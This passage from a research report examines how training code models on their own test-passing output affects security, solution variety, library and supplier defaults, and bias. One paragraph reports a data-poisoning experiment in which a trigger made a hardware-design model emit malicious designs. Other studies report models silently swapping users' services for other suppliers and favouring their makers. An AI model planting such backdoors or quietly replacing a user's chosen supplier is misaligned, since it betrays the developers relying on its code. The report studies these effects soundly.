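The first row is not directly comparable with the others. In the original study the request did not mention security, whereas Endor Labs tells the agent to follow good security practice. Endor Labs also leaves out tasks whose security tests depend on details a programmer could hardly guess, since a secure program could fail those tests.

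Small differences between rows mean little, because each combination attempts each task only once. The score of GPT-5.4 with Codex rose from 17.3% to 21.8% between two versions of the leaderboard, under the same model name. Models may also remember the historical fixes from their training data. Endor Labs tries to detect remembered solutions, with another language model making the final judgement, and doesn't count them. If they counted, Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3%.

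### Which way does a functional filter lean?

In the earlier odds calculation, a filter changes the share of secure programs on a task only if secure and insecure programs pass at different rates. These benchmarks don't report those rates. They count a program as secure only if it also passes the functional tests, so a secure program with an ordinary bug is scored the same as an insecure one. To find out whether filtering raises or lowers the share of secure programs, researchers would also have to publish security results for the programs that fail the functional tests.

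The lookup function shows how filtering by tests could favor either insecure or secure code. If a test looks up O'Brien, the apostrophe breaks the first version's query and the function stops with an error, while the safe version works. An ordinary functional test then happens to remove an insecure program. But a model can also prevent injection by rejecting any name that contains anything other than letters. That version is secure, and a test that looks up Anne-Marie would remove it.

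Zhao and colleagues asked agents to identify likely weaknesses before writing code, and in another version told them which weakness to avoid. These instructions made the code more secure but lowered functional correctness by 7 points. If secure programs passed 50% of the time and insecure ones 57%, five rounds of filtering would reduce the secure share from 20% to about 11%. However, the study's 7-point gap is between prompts with and without the instructions, not between secure and insecure programs. The extra instructions may have distracted the agents even when their code stayed insecure.

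The leaderboard offers some support for the opposite view, that more competent models write more correct and more secure code. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the functional score rose by 14.5 points and the security score by 14.0. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, they rose by 26.9 and 17.8 points respectively. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training for functional correctness, because the companies may also have trained the newer models to write secure code.

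The results for GPT-5.5 avoid that problem because only the agent differs. The model passed the functional tests on 84.9% of tasks with Cursor and 62.6% with Codex, but its security score was only 1.6 points higher with Cursor. That is fewer than two additional secure solutions per 100 tasks. This shows that functional performance can improve a lot with almost no gain in security, though it isn't a training experiment either.

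Older results also suggest that security does not improve automatically. SecurityBrief UK reported a security pass rate of 70% for GPT-5, compared with 50% to 60% for previous generations. Models from Anthropic, Google, Qwen and xAI scored between 50% and 59%, some slightly lower than before. The study behind these figures attributed OpenAI's lead to models that review their code before answering. It measured only security, so it can't show how security and correctness were related in individual programs.

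None of this shows whether filtering by functional tests makes code more or less secure. But even if filtering had no effect on security, much of the code left in the training data would be insecure. If a developer collected 1,000 of Fable 5.1's solutions to tasks like those in SusVibes, then at the model's current scores, 872 would pass the functional tests, and 498 of those would fail the security tests.

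### From vulnerable training data to vulnerable output

Insecure programs in the training data matter for later rounds if the next model learns to write similar ones. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code. Ten of them link vulnerable training code to vulnerable output, but the strength of their evidence varies.

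Some of the evidence shows only that training data contains vulnerable code. Jahanshahi and Mockus examined The Stack, a large public collection of code for training models, and found 19,944 files for which a newer version fixes a known vulnerability. Many of these files presumably compile and run, so a compile check would not remove them.

One paper found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than their fixed versions. This could be because the model learned from old code, or because the vulnerable versions were shorter or fit the surrounding code better.

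Experiments that deliberately change the training data give stronger evidence. Mankali and colleagues added malicious examples with a particular trigger to the training data of a model that writes hardware designs, and the model then produced the malicious design when a request contained the trigger. This shows that training can transfer a weakness, but the examples were built to teach a consistent link between the trigger and the weakness. Accidental vulnerabilities are more varied and may be harder to learn.

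Choosing training data for security can also make model-written code safer without making it less correct. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev trained models on pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs. Training on a set they had checked by hand gave better control over the security of the output than training on an unchecked set about 19 times as large, and the programs the model wrote also worked more often. Filtering training data with functional tests alone doesn't select for security.

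He and colleagues also report that Nie and colleagues extracted 1,076 apparently real secrets, such as access keys, from code models, but could not trace these secrets to particular training files. A program can contain someone else's key and still pass all its tests.

A model's code can become less secure even when the new training data contains no code. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained some versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on harmless public comments from websites and others on toxic ones. They then had the models solve HumanEval's problems five times and checked the programs with Bandit and Pylint, two tools that scan Python code for likely faults. Training on harmless comments raised the rate of flagged weaknesses by 16% relative to the original model, and training on toxic comments raised it by 34%. Functional correctness stayed the same or improved.

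The effect grew with longer training and was smaller in the model that specialised in code. Wu, Li and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language makes a model lose some of what it has learned about secure programming. The increase in real vulnerabilities may be smaller than these figures imply, because HumanEval's exercises rarely handle passwords or untrusted input, and Pylint also reports many faults that an attacker couldn't use. Still, a developer who looked only at test scores would not have noticed the change.

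This experiment measured security before and after training, but it did not train on programs that had passed tests. To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on test-passing programs and another on the same number of unfiltered programs, then test the security of both. An experiment that used test results as a reward would need the same comparison, including a measurement of the model's security before training. Neither the benchmark scores nor the papers on vulnerable data include this comparison.

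### Editing one program is not retraining

Claims that AI-written code becomes less secure with repetition often concern a model repeatedly revising the same program, rather than training on its own output. Wu, Li and colleagues cite research in which such revisions increased the number of vulnerabilities.

Suppose a user asks first for the email lookup, then for a search by city, and then for a choice of sort order. Each request adds an input to the database query, and the model could mishandle each one. It may also leave earlier mistakes in place because the new request concerns something else, so the program could have three weaknesses after the third request.

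Repeated editing doesn't change the model, though. If the user opens a new conversation and asks for the original lookup again, the model is as likely to write the unsafe version as it was before. The weaknesses accumulate in the program, which carries over from one edit to the next. In a training loop, the model carries over instead, so the relevant measure is how training changes its chance of writing unsafe code on new tasks. An increase in weaknesses over five edits is therefore not evidence of what would happen over five rounds of training.

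An editing loop can still make the data for a training loop less secure if developers collect only the final versions of code from long conversations and these contain more weaknesses than first drafts. That would lower the quality of the data once. The weaknesses would compound only if training on this data made the next model write less secure code, and that model's output then made the following model worse again.

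Wu, Li and colleagues also tested whether vulnerable code in a prompt leads models to write more of it. They took 200 functions with 75 types of weakness and gave six models either the vulnerable version or the repaired one. The difference in how often the models produced vulnerable code was between 1.0% and 5.5%, which was not statistically significant. Telling the models to imitate the example closely did not change the overall result. This doesn't mean that training on thousands of such examples would be harmless, because training, unlike prompting, changes the model.

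None of the main experiments with repeated training tracks security over several rounds, so they provide no direct evidence on whether vulnerabilities compound in a test-filtered loop. Haluptzok, Amin, Wu, Schröder, Lin and their colleagues reported whether programs or predictions were correct, not whether the programs were secure. *Chasing Shadows* comes from security researchers, but its evidence for collapse is the rise in perplexity.

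Such a study would be feasible because existing benchmarks provide both functional and security tests for each task. Researchers could keep some of the tasks out of the training data and run the security tests on the model's code for those tasks after every round of training.

### Adding a security scanner

A developer can add a security scanner to the filter and reject every program that it flags. This would probably remove the unsafe lookup function, because inserting text directly into a database query is a familiar pattern. But scanners that search for known patterns miss other weaknesses, which is one reason Vero and colleagues used real attacks. AI reviewers also miss many. Appen's *Security Benchmark* tested 21 models on 141 vulnerabilities that people had verified, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.4%. Appen sells AI services, so an independent check would be useful. Wu, Li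 and colleagues also found that models were unreliable at this task. Renaming parts of a program or adding fake safety checks could change the verdict, even when the program was just as vulnerable. As a rough illustration, suppose a scanner caught 62.4% of the insecure programs and never rejected a secure one. The insecure share of Fable 5.1's working solutions would fall from 57% to about 33% in one round, but later rounds would add little if the scanner kept missing the same weaknesses.

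## Loss of variety in style and algorithms

Most programming tasks have several correct solutions. These three functions all find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both:

```python
import math

def gcd_loop(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a

def gcd_recursive(a, b):      # calls itself on smaller numbers
    if b == 0:
        return a
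    return gcd_recursive(b, a % b)

def gcd_library(a, b):
    return math.gcd(a, b)
```

Suppose the tests check that 12 and 18 give 6, 7 and 5 give 1, and 0 and 9 give 9. All three functions pass, so filtering by these tests doesn't change their shares. Drift or sharpening could still leave the model writing only one of them.

Programs like these can differ in surface style, meaning names, comments and layout. Renaming `a` and `b` to `first` and `second` changes only the style. They can also differ in algorithm. The loop and the recursive version look different but carry out the same steps. A function that tried every number from the smaller input downwards would use another algorithm, which would be much slower for large numbers. Programs can also differ in maintainability, which is how easily a person can understand and change the code. The library version is probably the easiest to maintain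 because there is so little of it. A model that always wrote the library call would have lost variety, but its code might be easier to work with.

### Measuring the differences

The simplest measure of surface style is word overlap, which counts the names and symbols that two programs share. To ignore names, *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) used JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism in programming exercises. JPlag turns each program into a sequence of code elements, such as the start of a loop or an assignment, and looks for matching stretches. Two model-written solutions that differed mainly in their variable names scored 0.45 on word overlap but 1.00 on JPlag similarity. Another two solutions to the same task, one with a loop and one that built a list, scored 0.56 on word overlap and 0.68 on JPlag.

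JPlag compares structure, so it would probably rate `gcd_loop` and `gcd_recursive` as different although they use the same algorithm. Le Bronnec and colleagues define the diversity of a set of programs as one minus the average JPlag similarity over all pairs. If two of three programs are structural copies and each has a similarity of 0.4 to the third, the average is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.4.

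Another common measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct programs a set contains. It is 1 if all n programs are the same and n if they have nothing in common. The formula is

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by n. If programs are either identical or completely different, this equals the effective number of solutions described earlier. The Vendi score also handles programs that are partly alike. What it captures depends on how one measures similarity.

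Neither score measures maintainability. Researchers can measure it by asking programmers to change the code and recording how long they take and how many mistakes they make. Counting the lines in each function or the levels of nested loops is easier but gives only a rough estimate.

### Models compared with people

Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, compared the algorithms that models choose with those that people choose. They started with 11,690 programming-contest problems and the correct C++ solutions people had submitted. After dropping duplicates and problems with few solutions, they used two automatic measures to find dissimilar solutions. One compares the flow of data and control through the programs, and the other compares the programs' embeddings, which are lists of numbers produced by a neural network. Language models then judged the most promising pairs. The finished benchmark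 has 7,623 problems, each with two solutions chosen for their different algorithms and a larger pool of human solutions, typically about 25.

The benchmark covers three kinds of diversity: how much one model's solutions vary, how much different models' solutions overlap, and whether a model can reproduce particular human approaches.

To measure the variety within a model, Jangra and Muresan asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 test problems. The human solutions had an average Vendi score of 14.27. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, about a third of that. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 added about 1 to the score, and raising it to 1.2 added another 0.5. Asking the model to make each new solution different from its earlier ones increased variety much more. With this method, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, reached 70.5% of the human score,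 with 25 correct solutions from each.

Combining models helped less than asking one model for a new approach each time. The pooled answers of all 24 models to the plain request scored 6.69, while Gemma alone scored 8.83 when asked for new approaches. The models also tended to prefer whichever of the two chosen human solutions was more popular among people (a correlation of about 0.7), so different models often make the same choice.

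For the third notion, Jangra and Muresan checked whether ten solutions to a problem included both of the chosen human approaches. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B, with ten other human solutions for comparison:

| How the two human approaches differ | Plain request | Asked for a new approach each time | Told which approaches to use | Other people's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General strategy | 28.2% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 70.0% |
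| Technique | 21.8% | 37.9% | 40.9% | 59.0% |
| Data structure | 10.0% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 79.6% |

Gemma can evidently write many approaches that it rarely uses unless asked. Ordinary samples therefore understate the range of approaches a model can write. But self-training loops usually take their training data from ordinary samples, so approaches that appear only on request would still become rarer in that data.

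The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models because each pool of human solutions has many authors, and one programmer asked for 25 solutions would probably repeat some approaches too. The benchmark also favours problems for which people had found clearly different solutions, so the gap may be smaller on everyday tasks. The similarity measure is also imperfect. Given one pair of programs that a panel of six language models considered alike and another that it considered different, the measure scored the first pair as more similar about 73% of the time.

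### Training on correctness alone

*DivAlgo* compares finished models, so it can't show which part of their training made their output less varied. Jangra and Muresan cite Le Bronnec's experiments with reinforcement learning on that question.

Le Bronnec and colleagues trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three collections of programming problems, including MBPP. Before and after training, they sampled 200 programs for each of 915 test problems, which gives 2,745 comparisons across the three models. They tried several rewards. The standard one gives credit to every passing program. Another, designed to raise pass@k, gives credit to a passing program only if every other program in its group fails. A third adds JPlag diversity to the standard reward.

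| Reward | Less varied after training | More varied after training | Average change in JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every passing program | 57.2% | 36.1% | −0.046 |
| Only a program that rescues its group | 32.4% | 66.9% | +0.123 |
| Every passing program, plus diversity | 22.6% | 77.4% | +0.298 |

Training on correctness alone reduced variety more often than it increased it, but the average change was small on a scale from 0 to 1, and variety rose in more than a third of comparisons. These results from Le Bronnec and colleagues support a tendency towards repeated solutions, not a general collapse. The figures include wrong programs, so some of the lost variety may have come from mistakes. The researchers also measured variety among correct programs, but they compared the rewards only with one another, not with the starting models, so the size of the loss among correct programs is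 unclear.

The second reward uses the same tests as the first but had the opposite effect on variety, probably because it gives no extra credit for repeatedly solving an easy problem in the usual way. However, it raised pass@1 by only 4.5 points on average, compared with 9.5 points for the standard reward. How much variety a model keeps therefore depends on how training uses the test results as well as on the tests themselves.

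### Which stage of training removes variety

Developers usually train a language model on general text first and then in several further stages, often ending with reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of outputs after each stage of Olmo 3, a model family for which the Allen Institute for AI published the intermediate versions.

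Two versions of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct, went through the same three training stages with different data. Each model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally received rewards for answers that a program could check. Think imitated answers from two other models. Instruct started from Think's first stage and then imitated answers from a wider range of sources. Across 15 tasks, most of them unrelated to code, imitation removed 62% of the original variety in Think and 38% in Instruct. The reward stage changed variety by only 4 or 5 points, up in Think and down in Instruct.

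The results for writing code follow the same pattern. The scores below are the average difference between 16 answers to the same problem, measured with a general text embedding.

| Stage | Think, HumanEval | Think, MBPP | Instruct, HumanEval | Instruct, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before these stages | 0.411 | 0.291 | 0.411 | 0.291 |
| Imitation | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Better and worse answers | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
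| Checked rewards | 0.117 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.069 |

Little variety remained when the reward stage began, so a better test of the reward's own effect is a version of Olmo 3 trained only on rewards for working code, without the other stages. Its variety fell from 0.291 to 0.238 on MBPP but rose from 0.411 to 0.464 on HumanEval. Both changes are much smaller than the changes from imitation.

Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss of variety came from removing wrong answers, by comparing the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct ones. When they counted only correct programs, 38% of the loss remained on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, so most of the apparent narrowing in code came from losing incorrect programs. But a general text embedding may miss differences between algorithms, and a comparison of the programs' syntax trees suggested that Think's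 correct solutions were fairly uniform.

These results are relevant to self-training loops because retraining a model on its own filtered output is a form of imitation. However, Think learned from two other models, whose answers may have been much less varied than its own. A model that imitates its own passing programs starts with whatever variety those programs have, so its first round may not necessarily cause a similar drop in variety.

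### A loop that rewards variety

In *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026), a self-training loop became more varied over several rounds by some measures. The loop generated programs in Dafny, Verus (an extension of Rust) and Frama-C, three languages that support formal proof. Its filter accepts a program only if it compiles and passes a proof checker.

But the model also wrote the specifications, and some of them are weak. In one published example, the code joins a web cookie's name and value into a single string. The specification constrains only the string's length, so code that produced the wrong characters would also pass if the result were the right length.

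The system divides the work among three roles:

1. An initiator reads the description of a random GitHub project and up to two excerpts from the language's documentation, then writes a short program on a related theme.
2. A fixer tries to repair programs that fail the check.
3. An extender adds something to programs that pass.

Claude models filled these roles first and produced the initial training data. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then replaced them and trained on selected examples from the growing collection, for five rounds in Dafny and Verus and two in Frama-C.

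If the proof checker were the only filter, the model could succeed by writing ever simpler programs. Poesia and colleagues therefore also selected for rarity. They chose four features of a program, such as the arrangement of its loops, and measured the variety of each feature f in a collection D by its entropy:

$$H(f,D)=-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v),$$

where P(v) is the share of the collection with value v. Suppose that four of eight programs have a single loop, two have no loop, one has a loop inside another, and one has two loops in a row. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1.75 bits. It would be 0 if all eight had the same arrangement and 3 bits if all were different.

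Each program contributes −log P(v), which is larger for rarer values. In the example, a program with a single loop contributes 1 bit and the one with nested loops 3 bits. For each of the four features, Poesia and colleagues ranked the programs by this contribution. They took each program's best rank and trained on the top third of successful examples. Unlike a pass/fail filter, this rule gives rare programs an advantage, which shrinks as they become more common.

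The entropy of the four features generally rose from round to round. In the last round, Qwen's programs were more varied than Claude's original ones on every feature in all three languages, except for the length of helper proofs in Verus. Qwen also became more successful, matching or exceeding Claude in all three roles in Dafny and Verus. In Dafny, the median length of a program's largest method rose from 13 lines to 21, and the maximum rose from 95 to 154.

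More entropy in these features doesn't necessarily mean more algorithms. Three of the four are counts, such as the number of lines in a method, so a 20-line and a 21-line version of the same algorithm have different values. Poesia and colleagues also tracked three features that they did not reward: the language constructs used, the form of the logical annotations, and the themes suggested by function names. Claude's original programs remained more varied than Qwen's on these features. Because Claude and Qwen are different models, this doesn't prove that training narrowed Qwen, but rewarding variety in the first four features did not make Qwen's programs as varied as Claude's in the other three.

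The loop also had a lot of outside input, because Claude's programs stayed in the training collection and every new program began with material that people had written. When Poesia and colleagues left out the project descriptions, Claude kept returning to textbook subjects such as stacks and search trees. In samples of 128 programs, the entropy of its themes was 5.9 bits instead of 8.1, equivalent to about 60 equally common theme words instead of 270. Without the documentation excerpts, 4 of 30 language constructs never appeared. The researchers also did not run a loop that trained on a random third of the successful programs, so it isn't clear how much of the rise in entropy came from selecting rare programs.

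*Formal Disco* therefore shows that variety doesn't have to fall when a model trains partly on its own verified code. It doesn't show that rewarding a few features preserves variety in the others, so a developer who wants to preserve a particular kind of variety should measure it directly.

### When sameness does harm

If a model's usual approach fails on a hard problem, more attempts with the same approach help little. The flat pass@32 in the five-round MBPP loop is consistent with this, since the model became more reliable without solving more problems.

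Le Bronnec's diversity reward provides more direct evidence. On TACO, a set of contest problems, it raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1, the success rate of single attempts, only slightly over the standard reward, from 29.2% to 30.3%. But it raised pass@100, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts, from 58.5% to 68.7%. On another set of contest problems, the Olmo model gained nothing at pass@100. When Le Bronnec and colleagues rewarded diversity without correctness, the programs became more varied, but most no longer worked.

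A general variety score doesn't always predict how much a model gains from extra attempts. On HumanEval, Olmo's Instruct version scored lower than its Think version with one attempt (81.2% against 87.7%) but higher with sixteen (98.2% against 95.7%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think repeating the same solutions, but Instruct's answers to these problems were slightly less varied than Think's by their embedding measure.

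Programs that are alike can also share faults. Some critical systems run several separately written programs and take a majority vote, an approach called N-version programming. If each of three programs is wrong on 5% of inputs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.7%. If all three contain the same bug, the figure stays at 5%. Jangra and Muresan cite Almeida and colleagues (2026), who found that mixing models, temperatures and programming languages made such systems more reliable but did not guarantee independent failures. Filters that choose the most common behaviour are also less reliable when programs share bugs.

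### When sameness helps

Within one project, uniform code is often an advantage. Programmers can read unfamiliar files more quickly if names and layout follow the same rules, and many teams use automatic formatters for this reason. Consistency can also make mistakes easier to spot. If every other database lookup passes the user's input separately from the command, a reviewer will notice the one that inserts it into the command. A model that stopped writing the unsafe version would produce less varied but more secure code.

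Neither Le Bronnec and colleagues nor Poesia and colleagues tested whether people found the resulting code easier to maintain, so it is unknown how far these benefits extend to self-training. A training loop could settle on a clear or a confusing style, and code in either style would pass the tests.

Developers who want uniform code don't need a narrow model, because they can ask a versatile one to follow a single style. Getting a narrow model to depart from its usual approach is harder. When Jangra and Muresan told models to use the general strategy they tended not to use, the share of solutions that matched it rose from 15.4% to only 34.7%. For the strategy the models already tended to use, the share was 93.8%.

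## Default libraries, suppliers and assumptions about people

These two functions average a list of numbers:

```python
import numpy as np

def average(values):      # uses NumPy
    return float(np.mean(values))
```

```python
from statistics import fmean

def average(values):      # uses a module that comes with Python
    return fmean(values)
```

Both versions pass a test that expects 5 for the list 2, 4, 9, but the first works only if NumPy, a library for numerical work, is installed. When a request doesn't name a library, the model has to choose one, and its usual choice is its default. Models also have defaults for the programming language, for the company whose services a program uses, and for which facts about a person should count in a decision. Unlike most differences in style, these choices have effects outside the program.

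### Languages and libraries

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran each model three times on each of 525 Python tasks, telling it to use an external library but not which one.

The models used NumPy on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. They also used older libraries more than newer ones. They used pandas, a 2010 library for tables of data, on 58% of computation tasks and never used its faster-growing rival Polars. When asked to start a web server project, they used Flask in 88% of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9%.

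Each model used 32 to 39 libraries in total, which Twist and colleagues also consider a lack of diversity. But the reference solutions for the same tasks use only 34, so the models' range was about as wide as the tasks called for.

The default was even stronger for programming languages. On six sets of tasks that left the language open, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of tasks. Twist and colleagues then described five projects for which fast languages such as C++ or Rust are usually a better choice, including a trading platform that has to react quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. When asked which language suited each project best, the models named the one they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

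More recent studies suggest that existing code easily overrides a coding agent's defaults. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four agents on small choices in web servers, such as whether to return an identifier as a number. Without existing code to follow, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed it, again in 359 of 360 runs. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to software projects. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new library, and the agents used a more varied set of libraries than models had in earlier studies that didn't involve agents.

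Defaults therefore matter most in new code. Many of the self-training loops described earlier used short, self-contained exercises, which give a model little or no surrounding code to follow. The training data from those loops probably reflects the model's defaults more than the code agents write in existing projects does.

### Commercial suppliers

Suppose a program has to save a report in online storage. A model could use Amazon's service or Google's:

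```python
import boto3                          # Amazon

def save(name, data):
    boto3.client("s3").put_object(Bucket="reports", Key=name, Body=data)
```

```python
from google.cloud import storage      # Google

def save(name, data):
    storage.Client().bucket("reports").blob(name).upload_from_string(data)
```

If the developer has accounts with both companies, a test that saves a report and reads it back will pass with either version. But the choice determines which company the developer pays, and switching later means rewriting code.

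Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models to write programs for 30 situations, each with at least five suitable suppliers. Groups that maintain free libraries counted as suppliers. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if all suppliers appear equally often and approaches 1 if one of many accounts for nearly all appearances. The median was 0.80, which is the value the index would have if two of ten suppliers shared all the answers equally. For speech recognition, more than 78% of the programs used Google.

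These defaults don't simply follow market share. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that puts Amazon's share of the cloud market at 32% and Microsoft's at 23%. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was above 30%, but Microsoft's was 2%.

The researchers also gave the models existing programs to debug, extend, test, clean up or translate into Java. In 2.0% of 571,057 answers, the model replaced the original service with another supplier's. The rate ranged from 1.4% to 3.9% across models and was 0.3% when the task was to add tests or new functions. Some replacements in translated programs may have been unavoidable, because not every service has a Java version. In a separate user study, 87% of participants did not notice the replacement.

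Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose Google more often than Amazon, but so did Meta's Llama, so a preference for Google doesn't prove that a model favours its own maker. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, therefore used a control group. They measured how often a model used services from its maker or a close partner, then subtracted the rate at which models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI used the same services. These three companies sell none of the services in the benchmark. The three largest differences, in percentage points, were:

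| Model | Supplier | Single request | Agent building a ten-file project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |

For single requests, six of the ten models with a linked supplier favoured that supplier by a statistically significant margin. All seven that Catal and colleagues tested as agents favoured it to some extent. The researchers caution that the results don't show why, or whether any company intended this.

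In the agent projects, when Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in its first file, Google's average share in later files for unrelated tasks was 90.3%. Catal and colleagues see this as a possible path to dependence on one supplier. However, a model that tends to choose Google for every task would produce the same pattern even if its first choice did not influence the later ones.

### Assumptions about people

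This function decides whether someone is suitable for a job in journalism:

```python
def suitable(person):
    return person.degree == "journalism" and 30 <= person.age <= 50
```

Suppose one test expects the function to accept a 35-year-old with a journalism degree, and another expects it to reject a 40-year-old with a chemistry degree. The function passes both tests but rejects every journalism graduate aged 25 or 60, although nobody asked for an age limit. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (2023) describes a similar case in which GPT-4 wrote a function that rated candidates between 30 and 50 as more employable.

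Researchers can detect such rules by changing one fact about a person and checking whether the result changes. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used this test on 343 tasks, including decisions about university admission and social benefits. Each prompt gave the model a list of the person's attributes, some relevant and some sensitive, and a neutral description of the decision. Depending on the model, between 28% and 61% of the programs that ran treated people differently because of a sensitive attribute such as age, gender or religion. These rates, first published in *Bias Unveiled* (2024), come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku.

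Chen, Tang and Storer applied the same idea to GPT-4o and Gemini in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), using records from real datasets. They counted a function as biased if changing one attribute altered the decision for at least about 10% of people, a threshold they chose themselves. Bias remained common even after they tried several ways to reduce it. But one version of the request required the model to use every attribute, including age and sex, which almost forces it to write a biased function.

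In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models for bias in the code they wrote for decisions about hiring, college admission and medical treatment. They counted a program as biased if it added or subtracted different numbers of points for different groups. On average, 64% of the programs were biased when the models answered directly and 40% when they reasoned first. Rabbi and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-3.5. Its rate rose from 61% to 73% when they told it to think step by step and consider fairness. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results, and comparing the rates can't show a trend over time.

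All three studies gave the model tasks that included sensitive attributes, so their rates apply to programs that make decisions about people, not to code in general.

### Does filtering make defaults stronger?

A filter can strengthen a default if the test machine supports only some of the options. On a machine without NumPy, the first averaging function stops with an error at the import line, and the filter discards it even though the code is correct.

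As an illustration, suppose 60% of a model's programs for handling tables use pandas and 40% use Polars, and 80% of both kinds are correct. If the next model learns the surviving shares as a general habit, the earlier odds calculation gives these results:

| Test machines | Pandas programs that pass | Polars programs that pass | Polars share after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
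| All have both libraries | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Half lack Polars | 80% | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| All lack Polars | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filter may select an option that isn't the most popular one. On a test machine with no extra libraries, programs that use NumPy would fail while those that use only Python's own modules could pass, which would work against the models' habit of using NumPy. Accounts and internet access can also affect which programs pass. If the test machine has only an Amazon account, the Google version of the storage program fails, and without internet access both versions fail.

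A filter may favour some libraries even on a machine with every option installed, because the model may write better code with some than with others. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that AI assistants succeeded more often with mainstream languages and frameworks than with niche ones. If that difference holds between options for the same task, code that uses the mainstream option will pass the filter more often.

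Assumptions about people could become more or less common, depending on the tests. A test that requires the journalism function to accept a 25-year-old graduate would remove the version with the age limit. But tests written by the model might contain the same age limit, so the fair version would fail them.

Sampling temperature can also change a default, even without a filter. Rabbi and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised the share of biased programs from 28.5% to 65.2% for CodeLlama but reduced it from 40.1% to 19.4% for Google's codechat-bison. A training loop that samples at a low temperature could therefore make biased programs more or less common, depending on the model.

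None of these studies measured how much the test environment affects which programs pass the filter, because they examined finished models and did not train new ones on filtered programs. Researchers could measure this effect on filtering without any training by running the same programs on machines with different libraries installed and comparing which programs pass.

### Defaults in successive models

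Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026) compares five successive versions of Claude on the same requests. Each model worked as an agent on four new projects and received open-ended requests such as "add caching" (storing results for reuse). Amplifying sells such benchmarks to software companies.

Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool in 11% of choices, and Fable 5 did so in 21.4%. For caching, the share rose from 0% to 57%. The table shows how often Fable 5 chose the tools that led their categories in the February edition, which combined results from three earlier Claude models.

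| Purpose | Leading tool in February | Share in February | Share for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated builds and checks | GitHub Actions | 94% | 100% |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% | 100% |
| Managing packages | pnpm | 56% | 67% |
| Testing | Vitest | 59% | 59% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 90% | 52% |
| Putting a website online | Vercel | 77% | 50% |
| Managing a web page's data | Zustand | 65% | 47% |
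| Caching | Redis | 42% | 21% |

Some defaults grew stronger and others weaker, so newer models don't simply repeat the old favourites more often. The increases are also uncertain, because Stripe's 100% rests on only 21 choices and combining three models with different favourites can make the leading tool's share look smaller than it is within any one model.

The findings also depend heavily on what counts as a default. In the February edition of *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) concluded that Claude "builds, not buys", because its own code was the most common single answer overall. The July edition used the same results as an example of a model that buys, because 88% of its choices were existing tools.

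Anthropic has trained these models in many ways, and Amplifying's data can't separate their effects, so the changes can't be attributed to filtering. One answer shows how the working environment can influence a choice before any filter applies. Fable 5 wrote its own login system instead of using the Supabase service, and explained that only the user could create the account and keys that Supabase requires.

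### Sensible defaults and tests for fairness

A strong default isn't necessarily a problem. Twist and colleagues point out that established libraries are often more reliable and that common choices make code easier to share. They treated growth in a library's GitHub stars (bookmarks) as a sign of promise, but such growth doesn't show that the library suits a particular task better. Users who want Polars can ask for it.

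Specific instructions appear to work better than general ones. Zhang and colleagues tested both on requests chosen partly because they triggered replacements. Telling GPT-4o to keep the original service cut its replacement rate from 26.9% to 7.5%. Telling it to answer fairly and objectively raised the rate to 35.8%.

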